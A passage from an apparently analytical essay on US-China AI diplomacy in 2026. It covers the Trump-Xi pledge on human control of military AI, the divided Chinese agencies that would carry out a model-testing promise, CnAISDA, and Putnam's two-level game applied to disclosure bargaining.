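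A larger difference appeared after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for cooperation to keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but a Chinese official looking for instructions in the published text would find only the general principle.

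According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and said the two sides would share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have published the results of such an exchange. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

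### Access without power

Sheehan sees the same problem across the Chinese system. The people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power at home, and the powerful ones often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners.

CAC is the clearest example of an agency that is powerful but hard for foreign officials to engage. It has a direct line to the leadership, but most of its work concerns ideology and a domestic audience. It often dealt with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter the Chinese market, and it hosts an annual internet conference in Wuzhen. But as far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience discussing technical rules with foreign officials. Its staff also have reason to be cautious, since being friendly with the US government does little for a censor's standing at home.

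The foreign ministry's diplomats know how to negotiate, but AI developers don't need the ministry's permission to release a model. Party commissions have more authority than ministries, yet China has traditionally left most diplomacy to state bodies. Sheehan would therefore like more commissions to join the talks, as the foreign affairs commission did in 2024.

He Lifeng is a partial exception, because he combines high rank with long experience dealing with Americans, though that experience is in trade. If AI is added to his agenda alongside tariffs and rare earths, either side may be tempted to exchange a concession on safety for one on another issue.

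This is the judgement of one specialist, Sheehan, who points out that he has never been a diplomat. The United States has a milder version of the problem. Bessent leads the talks with China, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the AI discussions at a G20 meeting in September, and the two have disagreed about chips.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) shows what can happen when foreigners ask China for a single counterpart. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain. Foreign specialists told China that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Some leading Chinese experts who cared about safety began pressing the government to create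 one.

The bureaucracy debated the idea through the late summer and autumn. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed to own the new institute. The government eventually chose an association of existing organisations and launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025, about three months after the meeting that had prompted the idea. The association is not formally part of the government, though Sheehan and others have been told that it comes under the NDRC.

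An association was a convenient way to settle such a contest because several organisations could join it and none had to give up its work. But Sheehan does not name the competitors, and a united government might also have chosen an association. If China mainly wanted to be represented at foreign meetings, bringing its existing experts together was quicker and cheaper than building a new laboratory.

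CnAISDA can give foreign institutes someone to talk to. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, which is MIIT's research academy. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan are also involved. These organisations and people already have considerable influence on how China tests and governs AI, so China could end up using methods they learn abroad. Sheehan is unsure whether the association adds to their power. Because it is outside the government, it presumably cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or commit a ministry to anything. A foreign institute that signed an agreement with it would gain access to good researchers but would still need CAC for anything compulsory.

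### Following one promise through the system

Suppose that China promised to test its most capable models for dangerous cyber abilities before their release, and to share the main results with Washington. Sheehan favours a dialogue about testing of this kind, because such threats cross borders. Several Chinese bodies would have to act:

1. **Write the test.** CAC's standards committee, TC260, could define which abilities count as dangerous, probably through its new working group on AI safety. Compulsory testing has so far dealt mainly with political content, so the committee would need outside expertise. It could also stall over the threshold, since a strict one would delay many of the models that the NDRC wants industry to adopt.
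2. **Run it.** CAC already has a system of tests before release, and CAICT and other bodies under MIIT have technical staff. The Ministry of State Security is also involved in testing for software vulnerabilities. As an intelligence service, it has reason to keep a newly found flaw secret, while the regulators would want someone to fix it.
3. **Find every model.** A test attached to CAC's registration system would miss models that companies keep for internal use or offer only abroad.
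4. **Stop a dangerous release.** CAC can block a chatbot in China, but MOFCOM's export controls may matter more for an open release, which also reaches users abroad. Someone would have to make sure that a failed test at CAC stopped the automatic licence that MOFCOM plans for most open releases.
5. **Tell the Americans.** Somebody must decide what to disclose. A result that shows what a Chinese model can attack may also show what Chinese intelligence can do, so the security ministry would probably want a say. He Lifeng's trade team could pass on the results but could hardly declassify them.

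The first two steps are the most likely to succeed, because CAC controls many of the mechanisms they require and China has its own reasons to fear AI-enabled attacks. Disclosure seems the least likely, since the security ministry would have to do a lot for little benefit. Sheehan similarly expects that what each country does at home will matter most for now, and doubts that either will act only because the other has promised to.

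### Putnam's two-level game

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam explained how such divisions affect a negotiation. A negotiator plays at two tables, one with the foreigners and one with the people at home who must approve the deal or carry it out. The people at home may be legislators, but Putnam also included government agencies, so the idea can apply to a country without free elections. He called the set of deals acceptable at home the "win-set". It works much like Tsebelis's set of the same name, with the ministries as veto players.

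As a hypothetical example, suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much China discloses about its cyber tests. Washington wants as much disclosure as possible and will not sign an agreement for less than 4. China's chief negotiator would go up to 8.

| Most that the security ministry will accept | Possible deals | Deal halfway between the limits |
|---|---|---|
| It has no say | 4 to 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 to 5 | 4.5 |
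| 3 | None | None |

In the second row, division at home helps China's negotiator, who can truthfully say that anything above 5 would fail in Beijing and so concedes less. In the third row, it prevents a deal that both negotiators wanted.

Divided authority can also spoil a deal after it is signed. If the negotiator agrees to 6 without consulting the security ministry, and the ministry then releases only enough for 5, China has broken the agreement even though its leaders never decided to. Putnam called this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. The Americans would see the same missing information whether or not the breach was deliberate, and might wrongly conclude that China had signed in bad faith.

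Chinese negotiators can also exaggerate opposition at home, and Washington has few ways to check. But Putnam argued that a dictatorship's diplomats are less convincing than a democracy's when they cite domestic opposition, because foreigners assume the dictator can overrule anyone. Chinese officials rarely admit in public that their ministries disagree, which makes this tactic even harder to use.

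Foreign demands can also help one side of a debate at home. Putnam's main case was the 1978 Bonn summit, where Germany, Japan and the United States each accepted economic policies the others had demanded. He argued that this worked because an influential group inside each government already wanted the policy. CnAISDA began in a similar way, as the prospect of an invitation gave Chinese safety experts a new argument for something they already favoured.

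### When Xi's word is enough

One objection is that a promise from Xi is more reliable than China's divided authority suggests. No Chinese ministry can openly refuse him, and no election is likely to replace him with someone who campaigned against the deal. An American president's promise may last only until the next president takes office. Once Chinese officials decided to undo the sale of Manus, nobody in the system visibly resisted.

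The reply is strongest for a promise that a single chain of command can carry out. If Xi agreed to keep people in charge of major military actions, the army would have to comply, and the NDRC and the provinces could not obstruct it. Outsiders could hardly verify compliance, but that problem does not come from divided authority.

That argument is less convincing for the testing promise. Xi could order CAC, MIIT, MOFCOM and the security ministry to cooperate, and they would probably comply if the order were clear and detailed. But a sentence about keeping AI under human control is too vague to work as such an order. Someone would have to turn it into thresholds, deadlines and duties, and the agencies would bargain over those. Xi would also have to keep paying attention for years, as companies released new models every few months. He could also change his mind, since no court or legislature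 can stop him.

Some useful steps need little authority from above. In *Beyond the AI Race*, a short essay from Tsinghua University, Xiao proposes that the two countries compare methods of safety evaluation, agree on terms and rehearse AI failures together. Experts could begin most of this without settling which ministry is in charge.

An incident channel, which Xiao also suggests, is harder. Xiao warns that when trust is low, one country may mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and that AI acts so fast that there may be little time to find out. Xi can order his officials to open a channel, but in an emergency someone in Beijing would have to establish within hours whether a Chinese model was responsible. A private company, CAC's cybersecurity body or the Ministry of State Security might have the answer. Unless the leadership has decided in advance who may demand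 that information and who may pass it on, officials would probably have to refer the question to the top leadership before replying to Washington.
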